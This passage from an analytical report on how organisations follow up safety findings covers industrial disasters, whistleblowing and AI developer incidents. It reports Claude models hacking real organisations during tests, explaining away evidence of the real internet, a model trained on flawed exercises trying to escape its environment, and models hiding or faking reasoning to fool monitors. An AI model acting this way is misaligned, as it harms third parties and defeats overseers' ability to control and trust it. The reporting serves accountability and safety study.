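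The low threshold for filing makes workers less likely to keep quiet about a small leak, but a plant can collect thousands of reports a year, and an important one can look like all the others. Closing so many reports takes time, and staff can come to treat closure as the aim.

Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where acid ate a hole in the reactor lid, had such a programme. Staff had recorded acid deposits on the lid during earlier refuelling stops. In 2000 they closed a report by stating that workers had removed the deposits and seen no damage, although some deposits were still there. An independent inspector with a camera could have disproved the statement before the reactor restarted. Since 1990 the plant had also been considering cutting openings in the structure around the lid to make the lid easier to inspect and clean, but it had postponed the work several times.

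### Backlogs at BP and Grenfell Tower

After the Texas City explosion, BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine its five American refineries. The panel reported in January 2007 that BP had sometimes failed to deal promptly with safety deficiencies and track them to completion, including those identified by hazard assessments, audits, inspections and accident investigations. Some audit findings had recurred, which suggested to the panel that BP was not identifying and correcting the real causes.

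The panel also thought BP's audits concentrated on whether the refineries had the management systems the law required, rather than on whether those systems worked. A tracking system can pass such an audit even when the actions in it are late. The panel recommended that BP's board appoint an independent monitor to report on progress each year for at least five years. The board would then hear from someone other than the refinery managers whether the panel's recommendations had led to repairs.

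A landlord can build up the same kind of backlog. The fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people in June 2017. A tenant management organisation ran the building for the local council and hired an assessor to inspect its buildings for fire risks. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report (2024) found that the organisation had no effective system to ensure it repaired the defects properly and on time. It never cleared its large backlog of unfinished work, and its senior managers did not take the defects seriously enough.

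The fire spread so fast mainly because of the combustible cladding the landlord had added to the outside of the building, and clearing the backlog wouldn't have removed it. But many flat doors lacked working self-closing devices, so smoke got into the lobbies and the only staircase. A missing door closer is cheap to replace and looks minor in a register of thousands of entries, but door closers are among the few safeguards left once a fire gets out of a flat.

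Few organisations publish how many of their auditors' recommendations they carry out, but the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, publishes this figure for the agencies it audits. In its 2023 financial year, it reported that agencies had implemented about 75% of the recommendations it had made four years earlier. This is better evidence than most closure rates because GAO staff check what an agency has done before marking a recommendation as implemented.

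Still, like the invented plant's 95%, the figure gives a recommendation to update a form the same weight as one to fix a dangerous weakness. Four years is also a long time to leave a serious hazard unrepaired. Most of the recommendations concern how agencies manage money and programmes, so the rate is a poor guide to how quickly a refinery repairs its valves.

### Looking for the same fault elsewhere

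Replacing one rusty valve closes one finding, but other valves may have rusted for the same reason. Nuclear engineers call the search for them an "extent of condition" check. Where to look should depend on the likely cause. If acid vapour rusted the valve, the plant should check everything else that the vapour reaches. If an inspector passed the valve without testing it, the plant should recheck whatever else he passed.

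A company can also start a search because of another company's accident. Anthropic began reviewing about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. On 30 July, Anthropic reported the first three intrusions by Claude models, the earliest of which happened in April. Union Carbide, by contrast, didn't pass a warning from its West Virginia plant to Bhopal.

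Without OpenAI's disclosure, the incidents might have stayed hidden for much longer. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the three organisations said they hadn't noticed the activity. Anthropic's own monitoring hadn't caught it either. In a later post, Anthropic admitted that a large security effort in the spring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

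The first search missed the fourth incident because it relied on an AI agent to quickly pick out tests that might have had internet access. The search was looking for mistakes about internet access, so any list of such tests was likely to be incomplete. Anthropic staff found the missing set in August while gathering transcripts for METR. The incident, the earliest known, dated from January, so the company had failed to notice it for about seven months. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September, according to Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*.

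Preparing to show the evidence to an outsider exposed a mistake in the internal search. A plant can get some of the same benefit by having a different team compile the list of valves from purchase records instead of the inspection database.

Anthropic's wider search checked about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This is reassuring, but finding four known incidents is a weak test of a search. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16, and the people who designed this search already knew what the four looked like. METR (2026) also ran what it called an initial scan of its own tests, and at the end of August it had no evidence that agents had hacked anyone during them.

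### One finding becomes two

In July Anthropic said the incidents were closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models. On that view, sealing the test environments would have been enough to close the finding.

After a closer investigation, Anthropic withdrew that view in September. It concluded that the models tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. It also said it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written. This second finding concerns the models' behaviour, which better isolation doesn't repair. The company still thinks the incidents wouldn't have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended.

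Anthropic also acknowledged that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. It had seen milder forms of both behaviours, but it had never run a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no solution within the permitted limits. It has now added one, and expects that its tests have other gaps.

By 31 August the company had described a long list of corrective actions in its post on alignment and security. Some of them were still open:

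| Subject | Position on 31 August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Outside hacking tests of unreleased models | Resumed, with new rules for testers |
| Internal hacking tests | Resumed, with a classifier that blocks attempts to escape |
| Higher-risk training environments | Most training resumed; some environments still waiting for a manual review or a newer classifier |
| Faulty settings found in internal test environments | Repairs under way |
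| Controls to stop staff from accidentally running agents with weaker protection | Being built |

This is more than most companies publish about unfinished repairs. As a public register, though, the post lists no owners or dates for the open items, which would make them hard to forget. Anthropic may well have both internally.

### Testing whether the repair works

An engineer can test a new valve on a bench. Anthropic tried something similar by building simulated versions of the incidents and running several models through them. In one exercise, Claude Mythos 5, the model involved in the most worrying incident, was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved this way about 30% of the time.

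A valve that stuck 30% of the time would be better than one that stuck 80% of the time, but no inspector would close the finding. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the newer models did harmful things only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They might behave better on the real internet, or they might wrongly decide that it is a simulation, as Mythos 5 repeatedly claimed to believe during its incident. The test can't show which would happen, so the finding should stay open.

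Anthropic also checked whether its safeguards would have caught the original incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, caught the behaviour reliably. The classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth, and those in a product for autonomous coding would have blocked two of them. Another new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was happening. Without this test, Anthropic could have recorded the monitor as a completed corrective action even though it would have missed the most serious known incident.

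The nuclear rule would also require the company to find the cause. Anthropic searched its training data but could not identify a single root cause for the biased reasoning. It found that the behaviour was less common in its newer models, and that adding training exercises aimed at good behaviour reduced it further. A company can reasonably use a repair that works even if it doesn't fully understand the fault, as doctors do with some drugs. But it then has to retest every new model, because it can't predict what will bring the fault back.

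### Flags that reviewers dismissed

Anthropic had a related backlog of defects in the exercises it uses to train its models. Some exercises let a model score well by cheating, or can only be solved by cheating, and the company has found that such defects contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. By spring 2026 it was creating exercises faster than it could check them. An automated system flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to decide on each flag, and faults arose faster than the company repaired them.

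In April the company stopped all changes to its training exercises for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of those in use, and each had to be fixed and pass a new review before another training run could use it. Repenning and Sterman's capability trap is a reason to think the pause was sensible, because a team that keeps producing while it repairs may never catch up.

Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed a correct flag as a false alarm, and the flawed exercise stayed in training. A dismissed flag is more dangerous than an overdue one because it leaves the list of open work. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. It could also have a second reviewer, who doesn't know the first decision, check a random sample of dismissed flags to measure how often the first reviewer was wrong.

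To test the effect of such exercises, the company trained a model on 80 of them. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it was willing to give advice on making biological weapons if that would satisfy whoever was grading its answers. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly. The experiment shows that the flags are worth taking seriously, but not that a few missed flags caused the incidents, because ordinary training contains a much smaller share of flawed exercises.

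### Questions from Congress

Members of Congress wrote to Anthropic on 10 August to ask about the incidents, and the company replied on 24 August. On 2 September, Representative Greg Casar (2026), who led the first letter, called the reply insufficient. He said the company had not released the logs or fully answered most of the questions.

Several of his questions would belong in any review of how a company follows up its findings:

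- How many times in the past year had a model used inside Anthropic acted outside its authorised limits, and whom did the company tell?
- Were the three incidents the only ones?
- Had anyone warned the company beforehand that this could happen?
- Did anyone notice unusual network traffic before 23 July, and whose job was it to read the network logs?
- Would Anthropic hold back comparable training or releases until METR had finished its review?

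A week later, Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident, which answered the question of whether there were others. Anthropic also met some of Casar's other demands. The September assessment included results from the follow-up experiments he had asked about, and Anthropic published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident.

Casar also argued that nothing in the reply suggested that Anthropic's own systems would have caught the incidents. The company's account supports him, at least for the systems it had at the time. He was less fair in treating the unpublished logs as a sign that the company wasn't serious, because raw logs of a successful intrusion may expose the victims or help attackers. But he was right that outsiders couldn't test Anthropic's assurance that its ordinary safeguards would have stopped the models. An outside investigator with access to the logs could test it without publishing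 them, and Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for such an investigation. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and lets METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to staff, who are allowed to share confidential information.

### How much an outside auditor can verify

The value of an outside check depends on what the auditors can see. Brundage and colleagues proposed four assurance levels for audits of AI developers in January 2026, with very uncertain estimates of their cost:

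| Level | Typical length | What auditors could find | What they could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Differences between documents and practice; anything hidden on purpose | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Several months or more | Careless safety work; favourable results picked from a larger set | Problems in areas they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
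| 3, high | Several years | Most concealment; large training runs that the company hadn't disclosed | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, auditors rely mostly on what the company tells them. They might read its claim that classifiers protect every model and find that the classifiers work on the version they test. They would probably not have discovered that Anthropic's contractors used models without classifiers for eleven months. Level 2 auditors look for direct evidence, for example by repeating some of the company's tests and reading its records of decisions and past incidents. They might have found the gap, but only if they happened to sample the contractors' platforms.

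Verifying a repair needs at least level 2, because a level 1 auditor can mostly confirm only that the company says it has made the repair. Brundage and colleagues thought level 1 was achievable immediately and level 2 by about the middle of 2026. They recommended level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The two highest levels still need research, and level 4 would require checks built into the computer hardware.

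### What METR's reviews changed

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what an outsider can achieve with limited access. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its evidence included a survey of staff about how they used the models.

METR agreed with the report's conclusion but found its evidence inadequate. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The report's argument left out the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the research itself. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the rating. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

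METR then published two versions of its review, one of the report as first received and one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections. It advised readers to use the original, and promised another review if the corrected report contained changes that affected its opinion. Publishing both is good practice because it shows readers what was wrong before the company fixed it. METR also recommended larger surveys with more precise answers. Anthropic can't supply those by editing an old report, so someone has to check whether the next survey follows the recommendation.

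Later reviews varied widely in depth. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers said its feedback didn't change their conclusions. Reviewers who work only from a report can find weak arguments in it, but they can't discover that a safeguard it describes is switched off.

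In October Anthropic gave METR much more access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees got company computers, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can object publicly without revealing what was removed. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

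Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. But the developer still chooses its evaluator, so an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. A regulator or an industry body could choose the evaluator instead.

Redactions can also remove most of what readers need. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. This concern is legitimate, because a report that speeds them up could increase the danger it was meant to measure. However, METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible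 interpretations, so other experts can't check whether METR chose the right one. METR reduced the problem by listing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

### Stopping work until auditors verify the repair

An outside audit can still end with a report that nobody acts on. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a system that would make findings harder to ignore. AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers, and people may approve work they don't understand. In a comprehension audit, the staff responsible for a piece of research would have to explain it to independent auditors without help from an AI, in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes.

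Each audit would be in one of six states, and each state would have consequences for the work:

| State | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Pass | The work continues |
| Conditional pass | A manager has to fix a smaller gap by a deadline |
| Failure | Systems that depend on the work can't be released or used until the problem is fixed; a senior executive owns the repair and has a deadline |
| Unable to assess | The same restrictions as a failure, until the meeting takes place |
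| Appeal pending | Any restrictions stay in force |
| Remediation verified | Auditors have checked the repair, so the restrictions end |

The owner of a finding can't close it. The owner tells the auditors when the work seems done, and they hold a follow-up meeting to check. A team gains nothing by avoiding the meeting or appealing, because the restrictions stay in place either way. A chemical plant could do the same by treating any relief valve that misses its test as one that has failed.

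Auditors could check only a sample of the work. If a quarter of it would fail an audit, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, auditors would need 90 for the same chance. Bodkin and colleagues therefore want auditors to pick some work because it looks risky and some at random to measure the overall trend.

One weakness of the proposal is that passing the audit doesn't make a system safe, because a team can understand a dangerous system well. The follow-up also covers only the gap that the auditors found, and a team could study for it without working any more carefully on its next project. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme that makes this kind of understanding a condition for continuing, so there is no evidence yet of how much it would slow research or how many problems it would catch. The proposal also relies on the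 heads of engineering and research to enforce the restrictions, with auditors monitoring whether they do, even though these heads have the most to lose from a stopped release.

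## What to do when a finding is overruled

Suppose the site manager reads the inspector's finding about the rusty relief valve and decides to run the tank at full pressure until the autumn shutdown instead of limiting it to 6 bar. The inspector can't order the repair, but he can ask for the decision in writing, record his disagreement, stop the work, go to the board, go to a regulator or go public. Each step usually puts his job at more risk than the one before, so he should normally try them in that order. If the tank might burst tonight, he should stop the work before he writes to anyone.

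The manager may be right. He may know, for example, that a second relief valve protects the tank, so the inspector should ask for his reasons before assuming he has none.

### Putting the disagreement in writing

The inspector could send the manager this email:

> You decided today to run the tank at up to 10 bar until 1 October with RV-4 unrepaired. Please confirm this, and tell me why we don't need the 6 bar limit and who has approved the risk.

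A manager who was happy to say "leave it until autumn" in a corridor may not want to put that in writing, so an email asking him to confirm it may be enough to change the decision. If he doesn't reply, the inspector can write a dated note of the conversation and send him a copy. The main risk is that the manager takes the email as a threat and stops telling the inspector things.

If the manager confirms the decision, the inspector can record his dissent, explaining why he disagrees and what evidence would change his mind. He should attach it to the decision so that whoever approves the next extension reads it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a formal version of this process. Staff can file a differing professional opinion, and a panel that wasn't involved in the decision reviews it. Without some review, managers may file the objection and consider it dealt with.

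The inspector should be careful about how he keeps evidence. Copying confidential documents to a personal account may break his contract and give the company a separate reason to dismiss him.

### Why people seldom stop the work

Stop-work authority lets any worker, whatever their rank, halt a job they think is immediately dangerous. American rules require offshore oil companies to let everyone on a platform or rig use it without fear of reprisal. After a job is halted, a designated senior person decides when it can resume.

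Like the night-shift operator, workers hesitate to use it because they expect blame for a false alarm. In March 2010, a few weeks before the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded and killed 11 people, consultants surveyed its crew about safety. According to the national commission that investigated the disaster, about 46% of those surveyed felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. The survey asked people about their colleagues' fear of reporting a danger, which is usually easier than stopping a job. Fear also wasn't the only problem. On the day of the explosion, the crew misread a pressure test and believed they had sealed the well, so they saw no reason to stop.

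Stop-work authority is particularly ill-suited to postponed repairs. The rusty valve is about as dangerous on Tuesday as it was on Monday, so no single moment seems to justify stopping. If the pressure starts to climb, the danger becomes obvious, but operators may have only minutes to react. As with alarms, the plant can decide in advance that a failed relief valve means stopping the unit.

Managers can learn from how often people use their authority to stop a job. If nobody at a site of 500 people has used it all year, they are probably reluctant to do so.

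### Taking an accepted risk to the board

The head of internal audit has a duty to escalate that most employees don't have. If they conclude that management has accepted more risk than the organisation's risk appetite or tolerance allows, they must discuss it with senior management. If senior management doesn't resolve the matter, the audit head must take it to the board. This duty is set out in Standard 11.5 of the Institute of Internal Auditors' current Global Standards, which is reproduced in the State Internal Audit Advisory Board's *Lesson 13*, a course for auditors in Illinois. The Global Standards have applied since 9 January 2025, according to the Chartered IIA, the institute's British affiliate. The institute's earlier *Standard 2600*, which took effect in 2017, had the same two steps.

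The guidance accompanying the current standard advises the audit chief to speak first to the managers responsible for the hazard and try to agree on a new plan. The auditors should record management's reason for rejecting their recommendation, the name of the person accepting the risk and the date of the discussion. The guidance also says the audit chief can conclude that management has accepted the risk if a repair makes too little progress. This can apply to a manager who has postponed the valve repair four times, even if he insists he still means to do it.

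The board then decides what to do, so how well the rule works depends on the board. It also works badly if the directors have never said how much risk they will tolerate, because managers can then argue that they haven't exceeded any limit.

An ordinary employee can take the finding to the audit chief or write to a director. This works only if a director is willing to question the chief executive, and it will probably annoy every manager in between.

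### Going to a regulator or the public

A complaint to a regulator is most useful if it names the equipment, the danger and the rule that the company has broken. The regulator also needs authority over that hazard and enough staff to investigate. American workers who lose their jobs for raising a concern can complain to OSHA, but they have only 30 days to do so under the main workplace-safety law. The hazard needs to be reported separately, because OSHA will investigate whether the employer punished the worker and may never inspect the equipment.

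Going public can warn people in danger whom the company hasn't told, such as neighbours or customers. It makes most sense if the quieter routes have failed or would take too long, and if outsiders can check the evidence. It is also the riskiest step. The employee may reveal something harmful, the company may sue, and the law often gives less protection for speaking to a journalist than to a regulator. Anyone considering going to a regulator or going public should talk to a lawyer first.

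### OceanGate: an inspection and a dismissal

The American company OceanGate built a submersible called Titan to take paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic, about 3,800 metres down. Its hull was a carbon-fibre cylinder with titanium ends. In January 2018 David Lochridge, the director of marine operations, inspected the nearly finished vessel before his department took it over.

The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Submersible implosion and loss of life* (2026) describes what he reported. Pieces cut from the ends of the cylinder had visible gaps and separated layers, and a coating prevented him from inspecting the outside of the cylinder. He wanted to see the results of a full inspection before anyone dived in Titan. He also asked for proof that the window had passed a pressure test. The manufacturer had rated the window for only about 650 metres and told OceanGate that it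 needed more testing, which OceanGate skipped to save money.

The next day Lochridge met Stockton Rush, the chief executive, and three other employees. Aerossurance's *OceanGate Titan*, which reproduces part of the US Coast Guard's report on the disaster, describes a two-hour meeting that the company recorded. Rush said that OceanGate had hired Lochridge for his attention to safety, but that Lochridge's idea of the correct way was now "fundamentally opposite of the approach that I want to take". OceanGate fired him shortly afterwards and gave him ten minutes to clear his desk. The director of finance and human resources left at the same time because of safety concerns.

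Going to the board would probably not have helped. The Coast Guard concluded that Rush had deliberately sidelined the directors, and witnesses described board meetings at which he mostly presented his plans. He was also the board's secretary, the chief pilot and a major investor.

Stop-work authority also failed at OceanGate. The company's manual let the mission director cancel a dive. But when equipment failed in July 2021, with Rush aboard Titan near the Titanic, Rush refused repeated instructions to surface by dropping a tray of weights, because there was no spare tray and he was worried about later expeditions. He proposed waiting on the seabed for up to 24 hours until other weights came loose, and gave up the idea only when the crew released weights without losing the tray.

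Refusing to sign had more effect. The US Coast Guard (2025) reports that in the spring of 2019 the director of engineering told Rush that the hull was flexing too much and refused to approve dives to the Titanic. The refusal forced Rush to schedule more test dives. In May a pilot inspecting the vessel before a dive found a large crack in the hull, and that hull never went to the Titanic. Someone might have found the crack anyway, but the refusal made it less likely that passengers would be aboard when the hull failed. OceanGate fired the director of engineering in July. It told customers that the expedition was cancelled because the support ship had withdrawn, and didn't mention the crack.

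### OceanGate: the complaint to OSHA

Lochridge complained to OSHA in February 2018 that OceanGate had dismissed him for raising concerns about the hull's development and testing. OceanGate responded with a lawsuit accusing him of breaking a confidentiality agreement, CBS News reports. The two sides settled later that year, and Lochridge withdrew his complaint.

Titan imploded on 18 June 2023 on its way to the wreck, killing all five people aboard, including Rush. Unlike most managers who overrule a safety finding, he had risked his own life as well as other people's, but the danger to himself hadn't made him more careful.

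The Coast Guard's report on the Titan disaster criticised the "absence of a timely" OSHA investigation (quoted in Hawkinson, *Titan sub disaster report latest*). It also found that OSHA and the Coast Guard coordinated poorly over the Seaman's Protection Act, which protects mariners who report safety problems. The investigators thought that proper follow-up might have led OceanGate to comply with regulations or abandon the Titanic trips (The Maritime Executive, *USCG report on Titan cites glaring failures calling incident preventable*). They recommended that the two agencies agree in writing who handles such complaints and ensure that they respond in time (gCaptain, *Titan tragedy spurs sweeping safety overhaul*).

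The hull that imploded was a second one, built in 2020 and 2021, which Lochridge never inspected. If OSHA had required repairs only to the first hull, passengers could still have died in the second. But OceanGate reused the titanium parts, ordered an identical window and again operated without certification from an independent classification society. A regulator that had insisted on certification in 2018 would have covered both hulls.

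The remaining staff also learned from the dismissals what happened to people who objected. In 2022 a contractor passed on passengers' concerns about a loud bang inside the second hull. A director told her she had a bad attitude and said "we're innovative and we're cowboys". The company sent her home before her contract ended.

### Who the law protects at an AI developer

The whistleblower rules in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protect employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for a protected report or use a contract to prevent one. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk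 as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give anyone who makes a report monthly updates, and share reports and responses with their officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any whom a report accuses of wrongdoing. At OceanGate, by contrast, Rush controlled almost everything the board heard.

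If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to their punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway. Developers can also face financial penalties for breaking the Act's transparency rules.

Other laws cover different people and different complaints:

| Law | Who it protects | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
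| California's SB 53 | Employees who work on the most serious risks | Catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or colleagues who can investigate |
| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act since August 2026 | The company or an authority, and sometimes the public |
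| US Sarbanes–Oxley Act | Employees of listed companies and their contractors | Suspected fraud, including misleading investors | Federal agencies, Congress or supervisors |

SB 53's whistleblower protections have large gaps. A product engineer who notices something dangerous may not count as a covered employee, and outside contractors who test and rate models don't count. The Act doesn't protect anyone for talking to a journalist. A model that might kill ten people would fall below the catastrophe threshold. But large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, so an employee can report a failure to follow the framework without proving that it could kill anyone. An older California law also protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the government or a supervisor.

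The European rules allow public disclosure if an authority fails to act properly on a report, normally within three months, or if the public is in imminent danger. The European Commission's AI Office has accepted confidential reports through an online tool since November 2025. A researcher in San Francisco may gain little from these rules, because they work mainly through the national laws of EU countries.

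Federal whistleblower protection in the United States is patchy. Sarbanes–Oxley became relevant to Anthropic when its shares began trading publicly. An employee who believes the company misled investors about its safeguards may now have protection, but worry about a model isn't enough by itself. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report AI dangers and security weaknesses even if no law has been broken.

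### Company policies and whether staff trust them

A company's own rules can discourage reports that the law allows. In May 2024 Vox revealed that, under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing staff could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the condition and later published a policy on raising concerns, in which it offers a hotline for anonymous reports and promises not to retaliate. When the Future of Life Institute graded developers in the summer of 2025, OpenAI was the only one that had published its full whistleblowing policy.

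Anthropic's 2024 scaling policy let staff report possible breaches of it anonymously. It also ruled out non-disparagement agreements that would stop people from raising safety concerns.

There is little public evidence about whether staff know about these channels and trust them. The EU's code of practice for AI developers suggests anonymous surveys as one way to find out. A useful survey would ask whether staff know how to report a concern without their manager's involvement, whether they have done so, and whether they think it would hurt their career. Developers could publish the answers without revealing anything about their models. Gomez and colleagues found little sign that independent checks on AI developers covered how the companies are governed, so a channel that doesn't work could easily go unnoticed.

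### The staff who spoke to Axios

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November 2026, Mills (2026) reported that many employees no longer believed the companies' most powerful unreleased models could be safely released. The report drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said these models had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning or written a false version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

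The insiders disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. People also debated whether to keep future models for internal use. Staff with direct knowledge of the models feared executives would put profits before safety, and several employees thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

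OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company's responsibility started in training. The spokesperson also said the company might slow down or hold back even when that was costly, and had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security. After Anthropic's stock market debut, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said it wouldn't speed up training or releases until it was confident enough in its models' safety, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026).

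These replies don't contradict the staff's main claim. Anthropic's reply even supports the view that cancelling a release isn't enough. Neither company told Axios which test result would make it stop training, or who would make that decision.

Mills's account doesn't establish that executives overruled a particular finding. It names no model, test or decision, and some of the sources may not work at either company. Two dozen people are also a tiny share of the companies' thousands of employees, and Mills didn't choose them at random. The account is good evidence of a serious internal dispute, but it can't show how many employees are on each side.

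It fits with what the companies have disclosed, including the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and the break-ins by both companies' models. It also resembles the warnings that OpenAI staff sent executives before July 2026, except that the staff asked specifically for better monitoring of tests. An executive can dismiss a general fear that models are becoming uncontrollable more easily than a specific request.

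SB 53 wouldn't protect the employees for speaking to Mills, but it might protect some of them if they gave the same information to California's attorney general. Representative Greg Casar, who had questioned Anthropic about its earlier incidents, said the public deserved to hear from the employees directly, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. Congress could start with a private hearing, where staff could describe specific tests without making them public.

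### Mistaken warnings and leaked secrets

The staff could be wrong. A researcher who spends all day looking for dangerous behaviour may overestimate how common it is, or not know about a safeguard another team is building. Agreement between colleagues can also mislead, since they may all be relying on the same faulty test. An unnecessary pause would delay whatever good the model could do, and might help a less careful competitor.

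Executives can also be wrong, and they have more to gain from a release. Employees who own shares could lose money from a delay too, which makes their warnings somewhat more credible. A good way to settle the disagreement is to have someone with no stake in the release repeat the test. Both the staff and the executives should be willing to change their minds if the result goes against them.

The law protects employees who have reasonable cause to report a danger, even if they can't prove it. An employee who thinks there is a 30% chance that a model could cause a catastrophe will probably turn out to be wrong. But if the law protected only people who turned out to be right, that employee would have good reason to keep quiet about a danger worth investigating.

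The security objection is strongest against publishing technical details. An employee who posts a method for bypassing a classifier may help someone build a weapon, so a developer can reasonably forbid that. The developer has a much weaker case for keeping secret that a model failed a safety test, when it failed, and which executive decided to continue. An employee could give the method to a regulator with the expertise and security to handle it, and the public could still learn that somebody had overruled the finding.

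## Holding organisations and their leaders to account

Suppose the site manager keeps the tank at 10 bar against the inspector's advice, and in June it bursts and kills two operators. The inspector's finding, his email and the manager's reply then become evidence about who should be held responsible for the deaths.

### What a court has to establish

The rules vary between countries and offences, but courts and regulators usually ask who knew about the hazard and when, what they could have done, and whether they could have foreseen the harm.

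The inspector tested the valve on 12 February, the manager read the finding on 14 February, and the new valve reached the storeroom on 7 March. If the tank had burst on 13 February, the manager could truthfully have said nobody had told him. From 14 February he could have lowered the pressure, and from 7 March he could have fitted the valve, so the case against him gets stronger with each date. Prosecutors would also have to show that his failure to act contributed to the deaths. If a mechanic had closed the pipe below the valve, for example, a new valve wouldn't have helped.

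Harm can be foreseeable even if nobody predicted the exact accident. The manager only had to know that a tank without a working relief valve could burst. An organisation can also be responsible for a hazard it should have known about. For example, OSHA can cite an employer for a hazard the employer could have found with reasonable diligence.

Whether a court holds a manager responsible depends on the standard of proof as well as the facts. In most civil cases the claimant has to show that their case is more likely than not to be true, while in a criminal case the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A jury that was 75% sure the manager was to blame should therefore find against him in a civil case but acquit him in a criminal one.

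### Four disasters in court

Bhopal and Texas City both led to long legal proceedings. Two later cases were also about postponed work. In November 2018 a worn hook broke on an almost century-old power line owned by the Californian utility PG&E. The live cable started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people.

The other case concerns TEPCO, the Japanese utility that ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. In 2008 its engineers estimated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres there. The reactor buildings stood on ground about 10 metres above the sea. An executive asked for more study of the estimation method instead of starting work on defences. The tsunami of March 2011 flooded the plant, and three reactors melted down.

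The outcomes below come from the courts, OSHA, the US Justice Department and the district attorney of Butte County, where the Camp Fire happened.

| Case | What the company paid | What happened to individuals | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhopal | A $470 million settlement in 1989 | In 2010 a court sentenced seven former Indian managers and directors to two years each, then released them on bail | Supreme Court of India; Bhopal magistrate's court |
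| Texas City | A $50 million criminal fine after a guilty plea, and about $85 million in OSHA penalties | Prosecutors charged nobody | Justice Department; OSHA |
| Camp Fire | A criminal fine of about $3.5 million after PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter; a settlement of nominally $13.5 billion covering several fires | Prosecutors charged nobody | Butte County district attorney; US bankruptcy court |
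| Fukushima | More than ¥10 trillion in compensation, with state-backed funding | A court acquitted three executives in 2019; another court's order that four executives pay ¥13.3 trillion lasted from 2022 to 2025 | Tokyo District Court; Tokyo High Court |

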